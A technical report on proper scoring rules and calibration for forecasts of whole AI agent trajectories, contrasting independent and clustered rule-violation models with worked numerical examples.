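# Scoring and Checking Forecasts of Whole Agent Trajectories

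## What it means to forecast a whole episode

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome, while a point forecast names a single value. Meteorologists developed many of the methods for judging probabilistic forecasts, usually for one quantity at a time, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or how much. AI agents are a harder case. An agent here is a language model connected to tools; it picks an action, observes the result and picks again, sometimes for a hundred steps or more. Anyone about to give an agent access to a company's files wants to know what may happen over the whole run. They can't learn this from a list of probabilities for the separate steps alone, however accurate each one is.

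### Ten steps and two forecasts

An *episode* is one complete run of an agent, from the start of a task to its end. Its *trajectory* is the ordered record of what happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) represents a trajectory as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations. When a coding agent opens a file, opening it is an action, the text it gets back is an observation, and the state is everything that affects what happens next, such as the contents of the disk and of the agent's memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the run a trial and its record a transcript or trajectory, while Wang and colleagues use "episode" only for the chain of events inside a trajectory that links a fault to its consequences. An *episode event* is a yes-or-no fact about the whole trajectory, such as "the agent broke a rule at least once".

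Suppose an agent takes ten steps and has a 5% chance of breaking a rule at each one. That 5% is a *marginal forecast*, made for one step before the episode starts, ignoring the other steps. A *one-step-ahead forecast* for step seven is made after the first six steps are recorded, and may differ from 5% because of what happened in them. A *joint forecast* gives a probability to every possible trajectory. If we track only whether each step breaks a rule, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible trajectories.

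Many joint forecasts fit those ten marginals, but two are enough for most purposes. In the *independent forecast*, the steps are unrelated, so the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In the *clustered forecast*, one episode in twenty breaks a rule at every step and the other nineteen are clean, so that chance is 5%.

| | Independent forecast | Clustered forecast |
|---|---|---|
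| Violation at any given step | 5% | 5% |
| Expected number of violations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one violation | 40% | 5% |
| Three or more violations | 1.2% | 5% |
| Violation at step two, after one at step one | 5% | 100% |
| Violation at step two, after a clean step one | 5% | 0% |

The forecasts must agree on the first two rows. In the clustered forecast, any given step goes wrong exactly when the episode is a bad one, which happens 5% of the time. The expected number of violations is the sum of the ten marginal probabilities, 10 × 0.05, regardless of how the steps are related. All the rows below them depend on the *dependence structure*, which is how the outcomes of different steps are related beyond what the marginals determine.

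*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a coin. One forecaster believes that each toss independently has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Another believes that the coin has either two heads, with probability 2/3, or two tails, with probability 1/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for continuous quantities, the marginals at two or more steps never determine the probabilities of path-dependent events (those that depend on several steps together), because infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals.

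### Scores and calibration

A *score* is a number that a forecast receives once the outcome is known. In this report, lower scores are better. The usual score for a yes-or-no outcome is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

The Brier score squares the distance between the forecast p and the outcome y because penalising the plain distance can reward a false forecast. If an event's true probability is 30%, the expected plain distance is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, which is smallest at p = 0, so a forecaster does best by denying a real risk. The expected Brier score is smallest at exactly p = 0.3. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the search for a rule that dishonest forecasters could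 not exploit began with Brier in 1950. A score is *proper* if forecasting the true distribution minimises the expected penalty, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does as well.

For a quantity on a scale, such as minutes or dollars, the standard is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, and the bracketed term is 1 when the observed value y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for the question "is it at most x?" over every threshold x. An equivalent form that is easier to compute is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that an episode will last 10 or 20 minutes, and it lasts 10. The first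 term is 5 and the second is 2.5, so the CRPS is 2.5 minutes. The CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024, *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*), so a prediction of 15 minutes would have scored 5. For an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, the CRPS equals the Brier score.

Both scores are strictly proper for the single outcome they address. Averaged over the steps of an episode, they lose that property. In the ten-step example each clean step costs either forecaster 0.0025 and each violation costs either of them 0.9025, so the two receive the same average in every episode, whatever the agent does. The same holds for any other marginal score, since its only inputs are the 5% and the outcome. As a score for a joint forecast, an average of marginal scores is still proper: the true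 distribution cannot be beaten in expectation. But it can be tied, by any wrong joint forecast that has the right marginals, and more data will never break the tie. (A joint score such as the logarithm of the probability given to the whole trajectory would separate the two.)

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster says 20% about each of 100 episodes and 20 of them contain a violation, the forecasts are calibrated. Calibration alone shows little skill, because someone who always quotes the long-run average is calibrated too. Pic and colleagues therefore pair calibration with sharpness, the concentration of the forecast, and observe that proper scores assess both at once. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, distinguish scores, which are for choosing between forecasters, from calibration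 checks, which test whether a given forecaster's probabilities fit the observations at all.

Like a score, a calibration check tests only the quantity it is applied to. If the clustered forecast is true, then on average ten of every 200 episodes go wrong, each at all ten steps. That makes 100 violations in 2,000 steps, or 5% at every step, so the independent forecast passes a per-step check perfectly. But it also implies that about 80 of the 200 episodes will contain a violation, when on average only ten do.

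### Do real agents fail in clusters?

The clustered forecast is exaggerated, but agents' errors do seem to come in groups. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where to find a code repository. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. All of those idle turns followed from one early mistake, and a model that treated them as 81 independent failures would give the run a probability close to zero. Wang and colleagues also cite a finding that edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent, eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

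Such figures don't show whether one failure causes the next, since a hard task can produce both. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ruled out task difficulty as the explanation. They gave models the trivial task of keeping a running sum of numbers looked up in a supplied dictionary, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected, so this mechanism may matter less in agents built on them.

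Differences between tasks are enough to make outcomes correlated. Anthropic's guide gives the chance that an agent with a 75% success rate passes three trials in a row as 0.75³, or about 42%. That is fair for repeated trials of a single task. But the guide also describes an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Its average success rate is 70%, and cubing that gives 34%, yet the chance of three passes, averaged over the two tasks, is 43%. A forecaster should therefore expect successes to cluster, and failures too, but can drop this part of the dependence if they know which kind of task is coming.

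A *hazard rate* is the chance that a run that has not yet failed will fail at the next moment. The independent forecast implies a constant hazard, whereas in the clustered forecast the hazard of a first violation falls from 5% at step one to zero. Toby Ord had proposed a constant hazard as the default assumption for AI agents, but he withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found declining hazards for every model examined. Those data concern failure at tasks of different lengths, and rule violations within a run could behave differently. Still, they are evidence against independence as a default assumption.

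### Decisions that turn on the difference

Some decisions do not need a joint forecast. If each violation carries a fixed fine, the expected bill depends only on the expected number of violations, which is the same under both forecasts. A joint forecast matters when the consequences depend on how violations are distributed across episodes. An operator who must report every episode containing a violation should expect 40 reports per hundred episodes under the independent forecast and five under the clustered one. If a client cancels the contract after three violations in one episode, the chance of cancellation per episode is 1.2% under the independent forecast and 5% under the clustered one. Clustering can therefore raise or lower a risk, depending on the event.

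The value of a safeguard also depends on whether violations cluster. A rule that halts the agent at its first violation prevents nine out of ten violations under the clustered forecast, but only about one in five under the independent forecast, because most episodes that go wrong then have only one violation. A reviewer who reads one randomly chosen step per episode finds every bad episode if violations cluster and one in eight if they are independent.

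Evaluators face this problem whenever they estimate the risk of an episode. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one approach, which is to estimate a model's undesired behaviour before release by simulating its deployment in realistic conversation contexts. Anyone using a simulator needs its *rollouts*, the trajectories sampled from it, to reproduce the dependence between steps. If a simulator drew each of the ten steps separately at the correct rate, its rollouts would contain many isolated violations, which never occur in real episodes of the clustered kind. Planners in older fields face the same difficulty. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the examples of a warehouse that must hold a week's deliveries and a machine whose vibration must stay below a safety limit, and they warn that assuming independence typically understates how long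 a run of high values lasts.

Wen and colleagues show that choosing by marginals can give a poor result even when the marginals are exactly right. In their example, a service recommends two films to a viewer of unknown taste and wants the viewer to like at least one. Ranking by marginals selects two films with a 62% chance each, but there is a more than 10% chance that the viewer likes neither. Two other films have a 50% chance each but appeal to opposite tastes, so the viewer almost always likes at least one. The paper also proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1, acting on a joint forecast loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between that forecast and the best one the data allow. The bound is loose, and it is uninformative when d is 0.5 or more. On the artificial classification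 problems of *The Neural Testbed* (2021), learning methods that performed similarly on single predictions differed clearly on joint predictions of ten outcomes, and those with better joint predictions made better decisions.

### Confidence, event forecasts and distributions

Papers on predicting agents use "forecast" to mean three different things, and a good result for one does not imply a good result for the others.

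One kind of whole-episode forecast is an agent's confidence in its own success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines the target at each step as the probability that the current episode will eventually succeed, given the history so far. Earlier training methods used the probability that the current step is correct, which Hathidara considers ill-defined for long tasks because many paths can lead to the goal. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a run. Each episode either succeeds or fails, so the Brier score applies directly. But an agent can succeed through actions that nobody authorised, so even perfectly calibrated confidence in success may give an evaluator no information about violations.

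Another is an outside forecast, in which a separate model or a person predicts one stated fact about the agent's behaviour. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) train a model to read a single run of a reasoning model and predict how likely a rerun is to give the same answer, or how much removing part of the prompt would change that likelihood. These predictions concern repeated runs rather than events within one episode, but they take the same form, a number for a question fixed in advance. Levy and colleagues intend them to help decide whether to abstain on a single query, flag it or send it to a human reviewer.

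The third object is a joint forecast, a full distribution over trajectories, which gives a probability for every episode event. An event forecast is much weaker. "A 5% chance of at least one violation" fits both the clustered forecast and a world in which one episode in twenty contains a single violation at a random step, where the expected number of violations is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Perez-Diaz and colleagues show that one can estimate marginals and event probabilities by counting over sampled trajectories, but that going from these back to a joint forecast requires assumptions about dependence. Counting is unreliable for rare events. If an event occurs in one episode in a thousand, a hundred rollouts will contain no instance of it about nine times in ten. An evaluator who cares about a single rare event and can name it beforehand may do better to forecast it directly.

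## From step probabilities to an episode probability

One-step-ahead forecasts, made for every possible history, amount to a joint forecast over whole trajectories. So nobody has to list the trajectories, which are too numerous to write down for a real agent's run. An evaluator can score the whole joint forecast by adding up the step scores. Errors arise when someone combines step probabilities that leave out part of the history.

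### The chain rule for an agent's run

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Repeating this for a third event, a fourth and so on turns the probability of any sequence into a product of one-step-ahead probabilities. This is the chain rule. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, write it out for an agent:

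P(τ) = P(x) · P(o₀ | x) · ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) · E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here τ is the trajectory, x the task and o₀ the first observation. The history hₜ contains the task and every observation and action before the agent's action aₜ. The agent term π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the agent chooses aₜ given that history, and the environment term E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the next observation is oₜ₊₁ given the history and that action. The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the terms over all steps. If a coding agent runs a test suite, its decision to run the tests belongs to the agent term and the test results belong to the environment term.

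The formula does not assume that steps are independent, because each factor is conditioned on everything recorded before it. It needs a probability for stopping, since the agent can end the run at any step. The history leaves out the agent's private reasoning, so the agent term is an average over all the reasoning text the agent might have produced before acting.

When two agents work in the same environment, the environment terms cancel from the ratio of their trajectory probabilities, leaving only the action probabilities. The terms also cancel when two forecasters of one agent share a model of the environment, for instance because both execute the agent's commands in the same test machine. Otherwise, the forecast depends as much on the model of the environment as on the model of the agent. Whether an agent deletes the wrong customer's records may depend on which account a search tool returns,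 and a forecaster with perfect action probabilities but a poor model of the tool will misjudge the probability of the episode.

### The logarithmic score adds up over steps

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the score is measured in nats, and is 0.69 nats for an outcome forecast at 50%, 3.00 at 5% and 4.61 at 1%. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, which is why *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes it as heavily penalising any forecast that put low probability on what happened.

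A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so the chain rule gives

−log P(τ) = −log P(x) − log P(o₀ | x) − ∑ log π(aₜ | hₜ) − ∑ log E(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

The trajectory's score is therefore the sum of the one-step-ahead scores along the history that occurred. An evaluator can compute it while the agent runs, and can report the agent and environment sums separately to see where a forecaster scores poorly.

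The logarithmic score is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel split its expected value into two parts. One is the entropy of the true distribution, which remains even for a perfect forecast because the outcome is uncertain. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the forecast, which is zero only when the two agree. Fujikawa and colleagues apply the chain rule to this divergence as well. For two agents in the same environment, it equals the sum of the divergences between their action probabilities at each step, averaged over the histories that the first agent visits.

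Collecting those histories takes many runs when there are many agents to compare, so the team tested a shortcut that scores every agent on one shared pool of recorded runs. For eight models in ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the shortcut ranked the 28 pairs in nearly the same order as the measured divergences did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but it overestimated the divergences by a median factor of 7.5. Approximations unrelated to the shared runs account for part of the overestimate. Still, an evaluator who wants to know the size of a forecaster's error should score the forecaster on runs of the agent it is forecasting.

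### Which sums of step scores test the joint forecast

The logarithm is not the only score that works this way. Pacchiardi, Dueben and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, prove that adding up any strictly proper score of one-step-ahead forecasts gives a strictly proper score of the joint forecast. Statisticians call such a sum a prequential score, short for "predictive sequential". The proof goes as follows:

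1. The first forecast and all the one-step-ahead forecasts together fix the joint distribution, by the chain rule.
2. After any given history, a proper score makes the true distribution of the next step the best forecast in expectation.
3. Averaging over the histories that really occur preserves this, so no joint forecast can beat the truth on the sum.
4. With a strictly proper score, a tie requires the right forecast after every history that can occur, and by the first point that means the right joint distribution.

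*Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) allows a different scoring rule at each step, and the choice of rule may depend on what has happened so far. This suits agents, whose steps produce different kinds of outcome. An evaluator might use the CRPS for how long a command takes and the Brier score for which of several tools the agent chooses. *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (Steinwart and Ziegel, 2017) gives a version of the Brier score for categories, which here is the sum of the squared probabilities, plus 1, minus twice the probability of the tool that the agent chose.

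A sum of marginal scores fails at the fourth point, because a tie requires only the right marginals. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) states that marginal scores can identify the true marginals but not the correlation structure. (It nevertheless calls the sum strictly proper, which holds only if one regards two forecasts with the same marginals as the same forecast.)

Forecasts made a few steps ahead fall in between. Pacchiardi and colleagues show that a forecast made two steps ahead cannot use the intervening step, so the sum of such forecasts misses any dependence that runs through that step. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of a violation, but steps one and two go wrong together or not at all, as do steps three and four, and so on, with each pair independent of the others. Every forecast made two steps ahead is then 5%, the same as under independence. But the chance of at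 least one violation in ten steps is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, whereas independence implies 40%. An evaluator who lets a forecaster see the record only every other step cannot test whether it captures this kind of dependence.

A strictly proper score ranks the true probabilities first in expectation, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose a disastrous action has a 1% chance at some step, and one forecaster gives it 0% while another gives it 10%. The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher because 0% is closer to 1%. The logarithmic score ranks the second higher because the action will eventually occur and give the first an infinite loss. For rare and serious events, an evaluator probably wants the logarithmic ranking.

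### The ten-step example, scored both ways

The independent and clustered forecasts both give a 5% chance of a violation at each of ten steps. The table shows the expected loss per episode if the independent forecast is true and if the clustered forecast is true, and it leaves out the task and the environment.

| | Independent forecast | Clustered forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations really cluster** | | |
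| Joint log score | 1.985 | 0.199 |
| Summed marginal log scores | 1.985 | 1.985 |
| Summed one-step-ahead Brier scores | 0.475 | 0.048 |
| **Violations are really independent** | | |
| Joint log score | 1.985 | infinite |
| Summed marginal log scores | 1.985 | 1.985 |
| Summed one-step-ahead Brier scores | 0.475 | 0.903 |

Suppose first that violations cluster. In the 95% of episodes that stay clean, the clustered forecast gives the outcome a probability of 0.95 and loses 0.051 nats, while the independent forecast gives it 0.95¹⁰ and loses 0.513. In the other 5%, where all ten steps go wrong, they lose 3.00 and 29.96 nats. The expected losses, weighted by 0.95 and 0.05, are 0.199 and 1.985 nats. Both forecasts give a 5% chance of violation at step one, so they lose the same amount there. From step two on, the clustered forecast predicts each step with certainty and loses nothing, while the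 independent forecast still gives each step a 5% chance of violation and continues to lose.

Clean episodes also help distinguish the two forecasts. Each one is 1.59 times as probable under the clustered forecast as under the independent one, so after twenty clean episodes in a row the likelihood ratio is about 10,000 to one in favour of the clustered forecast. A per-step calibration check on the same 200 steps would show only that the 5% rate looks too high.

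If the steps are instead independent, 40% of episodes have some steps that go wrong and others that don't. The clustered forecast gave every such trajectory a probability of zero, so the first one makes its average log loss infinite, however good the later forecasts are. The Brier version stays finite. The figure of 0.903 assumes that the forecaster keeps predicting a repeat of step one, because the clustered forecast doesn't define what to expect after a history it had ruled out. The marginal sums are again equal.

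An infinite penalty seems fair here, since the clustered forecaster gave zero probability to something that happens in two episodes out of five. But an excellent forecaster who overlooked a single one-in-a-million trajectory would get the same penalty if it occurred. Forecasters usually guard against this by mixing in some of a broader forecast. If the clustered forecaster gives the independent forecast 1% weight, their expected loss rises by 0.004 nats when violations cluster, and falls from infinity to about 3.6 nats when they don't. In general, if a forecast gives 1% weight to another, its loss in any one episode can exceed the other's by at most log 100, or 4.6 nats.

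### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated episodes

Agent researchers often multiply calibrated step confidences to get a confidence for the whole run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that this can fail even when the step confidences are perfectly calibrated. They require a confidence about the whole episode to be calibrated separately at each checkpoint, counting only the episodes that last that long, so that underconfidence early in a run cannot offset overconfidence later.

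Their counterexample is an agent whose two steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. The episode succeeds only if both steps do. If both steps succeed only on heads, a constant confidence of ½ is calibrated at each step. The product of the two confidences is ¼, but the episode succeeds half the time. If instead step one succeeds only on heads and step two only on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still ¼, but the episode never succeeds.

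This is consistent with the result that step scores test the joint forecast, because calibration is a weaker requirement than strict propriety. A constant forecast of ½ is calibrated but ignores the history. A forecaster who uses the history would know the result of step two for certain after seeing step one succeed. In the first version of the example, the constant forecaster loses 1.39 nats per episode and the one who uses the history loses 0.69, so the summed log score detects a fault that the step-level calibration check misses.

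For any two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, and joint success is 0.855 instead of 0.81. The possible error is lopsided when steps are reliable. Two 90% steps can never both succeed more than 90% of the time or less than 80%, so dependence can add nine percentage points to the naive figure of 81% but take away only one.

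With three or more steps, success rates and pairwise correlations don't determine the probability that every step succeeds. Suppose steps one and two are decided by independent fair coin flips, and step three succeeds only when the first two have the same outcome. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated, yet all three succeed a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if all three were independent. If step three instead succeeds only when the first two differ, the pairs are still uncorrelated, but all three never succeed together. An evaluator who has estimated every step's success rate and every pairwise correlation from an agent's logs may therefore still be badly wrong about the episode probability.

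### The right product and the size of the error

Multiplication does work if each factor is the right conditional probability. Let λₜ be the hazard at step t, the chance that the step fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. Then the probability R that the whole episode succeeds is

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) ⋯ (1 − λ_T)

whatever the dependence between steps. If success means an episode without violations, this product is 95% under the clustered forecast, whose hazard is zero after step one. The product of the marginals is 60%.

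Lin and colleagues also work out how far the product of marginals can stray. Write pₖ for the marginal success probability of step k and qₖ = 1 − λₖ for its success probability after a clean start. Begin with the correct product of all the q's and replace them by p's one at a time, from the last step backwards. Each replacement changes the product a little, and the changes add up to the total error:

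R − ∏ pₜ = ∑ₖ (q₁ ⋯ qₖ₋₁)(qₖ − pₖ)(pₖ₊₁ ⋯ p_T), summed from k = 2

The sum starts at two because q₁ and p₁ are the same. Every factor multiplying (qₖ − pₖ) lies between 0 and 1, so the error is at most the sum of the gaps |qₖ − pₖ|. The ten-step example has nine gaps of 0.05, so the bound is 0.45, while the actual error is 0.35.

Each gap depends on how strongly a step's success goes along with a clean record up to that point:

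qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

where Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that the first k − 1 steps all succeed and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and success at step k. The last factor grows as clean records become rare, so a weak correlation can open a wide gap late in a long episode. For the same reason the bound soon loses its value. In an illustration with twenty steps and a 10% hazard at each, it exceeds 1, the largest error possible, once the correlations reach about 0.13. The identity above it remains exact at any length.

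The sign of the correlation also shows which way the product of marginals errs. If success tends to follow success, as Lin and colleagues found in the agent runs they measured, the product understates the chance that the episode succeeds. So when the product of an agent's stated confidences is too high, positive dependence between its steps cannot be the whole explanation, and the evaluator should check the confidences themselves. They may be too high, or they may rise and fall together across tasks, which raises the average product even if each step is calibrated, since calibration at each step fixes only the average confidence. Suppose a two-step agent is correctly 100% confident at each step of easy tasks and 50% confident at each step of hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Its average confidence is 75%, which squares to 56%, but the average of the products is 62.5%.

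While watching an agent work, a forecaster can condition the hazard on the full record so far. This is a one-step-ahead forecast, but the agent may already have failed even if the record shows no failure. Before the run starts there is no record, so the forecaster has to average over all the histories that might arise. With ten yes-or-no steps, a computer can sum over all 1,024 possible histories. For a real agent, the forecaster must sample rollouts, feeding each predicted step back in as history. Errors can build up as the rollouts drift away from anything the agent would do.

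Hazards get harder to estimate from data with every step, because only episodes that are still clean contribute. With 1,000 episodes and a constant hazard of 5%, about 81 are left at step 50, and the standard error of the estimated hazard there is 2.4 percentage points, about half the hazard. Lin and colleagues suggest that, with enough labelled runs, calibrating a forecast of the whole episode directly may be better.

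### When a failed step can be repaired

All of these formulas assume that an episode succeeds exactly when every step does, so no later step can repair a failure. But many agents retry a tool call that timed out or rewrite code that failed its tests, and then finish the task. For such an agent, multiplying step success rates gives the chance of a flawless run, which can be far below the chance of completing the task.

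For rule violations the assumption holds automatically. An episode has no violation only if every step is free of violations, and an apology at step nine does not undo an email sent at step four. An evaluator can therefore use the hazard formula unchanged for rule violations, even for agents that recover well from their mistakes, but should check the assumption before using the formula for task success.

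Lin and colleagues also consider "survival" labels, which make the link between steps and episode true by construction. A step counts as successful if the run up to that point can still end in success. A timeout that the agent can recover from is therefore not a failure, but a step that achieves its own aim and makes the goal unreachable is. In the second version of the coin example, step two fails whenever step one succeeds, so the episode can never succeed. Under survival labels, step one always counts as a failure, so a confidence of ½ is no longer calibrated for it and the example is no longer a counterexample.

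Survival labels stop the product of marginals from overstating the chance of success, but the product can still understate it, so the authors go too far in concluding that these labels remove the problem altogether. In the first version, where both steps succeed on heads, the survival labels are the same as the original ones. A confidence of ½ is still calibrated at both steps, and the product is still ¼ when the true probability is ½. Under survival labels, a run that has failed once stays failed, so the chance that the episode succeeds is the success rate of the last step. Multiplying in the earlier rates counts the same failures again.

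Survival labels are hard to observe because they depend on whether any successful continuation exists, which the step itself does not show. One can estimate a label by restarting the agent from the same point many times, but that amounts to solving the original forecasting problem at every step. Ordinary labels are easier to observe, but the forecaster must then model the dependence between steps.

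### Limits of the log score

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the exact trajectory that occurred, so a forecast gets no credit for probability placed on an almost identical one. This penalizes a forecaster who can predict an agent's action but not its exact wording. For example, the commands "ls -la" and "ls -al" list the same files. A forecaster who is certain that the agent will list the files, but splits the probability evenly between the two spellings, loses 0.69 nats. A forecaster who is only 60% sure of the action, but knows which spelling the agent uses, loses 0.51 nats and so scores better despite predicting the action less well.

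The solution in principle is to convert each action to a standard form and add up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it, which is how Fujikawa and colleagues define an action's probability. In their measurements, however, they counted only one standard encoding of each action as text, a shortcut they say can be corrected where every possible action can be listed. For free-form actions, someone has to decide which ones count as the same, and Lin and colleagues observe that this depends on their consequences for the task as well as their meaning. For example, two emails with the same content are not equivalent if one goes to the wrong person. The score then tests only the forecast of the grouped record, whatever grouping the evaluator picks. The ten-step example uses an extreme form of grouping, which reduces each step to "violation" or "no violation".

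The score also grows with episode length. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 19.85 nats on a hundred independent steps with a 5% violation rate, ten times its score on ten steps. Long runs therefore dominate an average, and comparing forecasters on different sets of episodes means little. Lin and colleagues warn that if long outputs are also more often wrong, a measure that merely tracks length will appear to predict errors.

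Dividing each episode's loss by its number of steps makes the score improper when the length is uncertain. Suppose episodes last 10 or 40 steps with equal probability, and only the length is uncertain. The loss on a short episode then gets four times the weight of the loss on a long one, so the forecaster does best by forecasting an 80% chance of a short episode. Dividing the total loss over all episodes by the total number of steps avoids this, because the divisor is the same for every forecaster.

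Finally, the score requires the probability of the observed trajectory, which many forecasters cannot supply. Fujikawa and colleagues had to restrict their study to models with public weights because some commercial interfaces do not return the probability of a given text. A simulator may produce only rollouts, and counting how many match the observed trajectory is rarely a useful way to estimate its probability. Under the independent forecast, a run with violations only at steps three and seven has a probability of 0.17%, so a hundred rollouts will contain no match about 85% of the time. The estimated loss will then be infinite, even though the forecast may be exactly right. Waghmare and Ziegel describe kernel scores, a family of proper scores that an evaluator can estimate without bias from samples alone. The family includes the Brier score and the CRPS but, as Steinwart and Ziegel note,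 not the logarithmic score.

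## Scores that need only sampled trajectories

A simulator that produces only rollouts can still receive a proper score for its joint forecast. An evaluator compares the rollouts with the observed trajectory, and with one another, using a distance or a few summary numbers. Unlike the logarithmic score, this comparison can give partial credit to a rollout that nearly matches what the agent did. But the result depends on the chosen distance or summary, and with some choices, certain errors cannot be detected however much data is collected.

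### The energy score

The energy score is the CRPS with whole trajectories in place of single numbers. Write a trajectory of T steps as a list of numbers y = (y₁, …, y_T), and let ‖x − y‖ be the straight-line distance between two such lists, the square root of the summed squared differences. Then

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where X and X′ are independent rollouts from the forecast F. The first term is the average distance from a rollout to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread. Without it, a forecaster would do best by issuing one central trajectory with certainty.

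From m rollouts x₁, …, xₘ, an evaluator can estimate the score by

(1/m) ∑ᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − 1/(2m(m − 1)) ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ≠ᵢ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Waghmare and Ziegel note that this estimate is unbiased. Even two rollouts per episode are therefore enough if there are many episodes to average over. Dividing by 2m² instead counts each rollout's zero distance to itself, which raises the score by ½E‖X − X′‖/m and penalises forecasts with more spread. The number of pairs grows with the square of m, and 1,000 rollouts make 499,500 pairs. In *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, Ziel and Berk suggest comparing each rollout with only the next few when m is large, which loses some precision but keeps the amount of computation proportional to m.

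The energy score is strictly proper for any forecast whose expected distances are finite. It remains strictly proper if the evaluator raises every distance to a power between 0 and 2. At a power of exactly 2, as Pic and colleagues point out, it becomes the squared error of the forecast mean and no longer measures dependence. If a trajectory records both minutes and yes-or-no violations, the minutes will dominate the distance unless the evaluator rescales them.

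Suppose again that violations cluster, so that 95% of episodes are clean and 5% have violations at all ten steps. These two trajectories are √10, or 3.16, apart. The clustered forecast has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.05 × 3.16 = 0.150. The independent forecast's rollouts are on average 0.441 from the clean trajectory and 3.080 from the bad one, and half their average distance from each other is 0.378. The independent forecast therefore scores 0.063 on clean episodes and 2.702 on bad ones, or 0.195 on average. The clustered forecast scores 0.008 on clean episodes and 2.854 on bad ones, so its average is better only because it does better on the clean episodes.

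The gap between the two forecasts is 0.045. If violations are actually independent, the clustered forecast scores worse by the same 0.045, whereas its expected log score is infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that every score built like the energy score has this symmetry and that, under mild conditions, no other score does.

A forecast that no violation will happen scores 0.05 × 3.16 = 0.158. This is better than the independent forecast's score and close to the best possible score, even though the forecast assigns zero probability to a real risk. An evaluator who worries about rare violations should therefore not rank forecasters by the energy score alone.

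### The variogram score

Scheuerer and Hamill introduced the variogram score in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015) because they found the energy score rather insensitive to wrong correlations, a finding that Ziel and Berk dispute. It compares how much two steps differ in the outcome with how much the forecast expects them to differ:

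VS(F, y) = ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The power p is usually ½ or 1. It makes no difference for yes-or-no steps, because their differences are always 0 or 1. Perez-Diaz and colleagues explain that an evaluator can use the weights wᵢⱼ to emphasise dependence between neighbouring steps or between distant ones. If distant steps are weakly related, giving those pairs smaller weights reduces the noise in the score.

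The evaluator estimates the score by replacing each expectation with an average over rollouts. Computing time is proportional to the number of rollouts and, because the score uses every pair of steps, grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A 100-step run has 4,950 pairs. With few rollouts, sampling error inflates the squared terms in the score.

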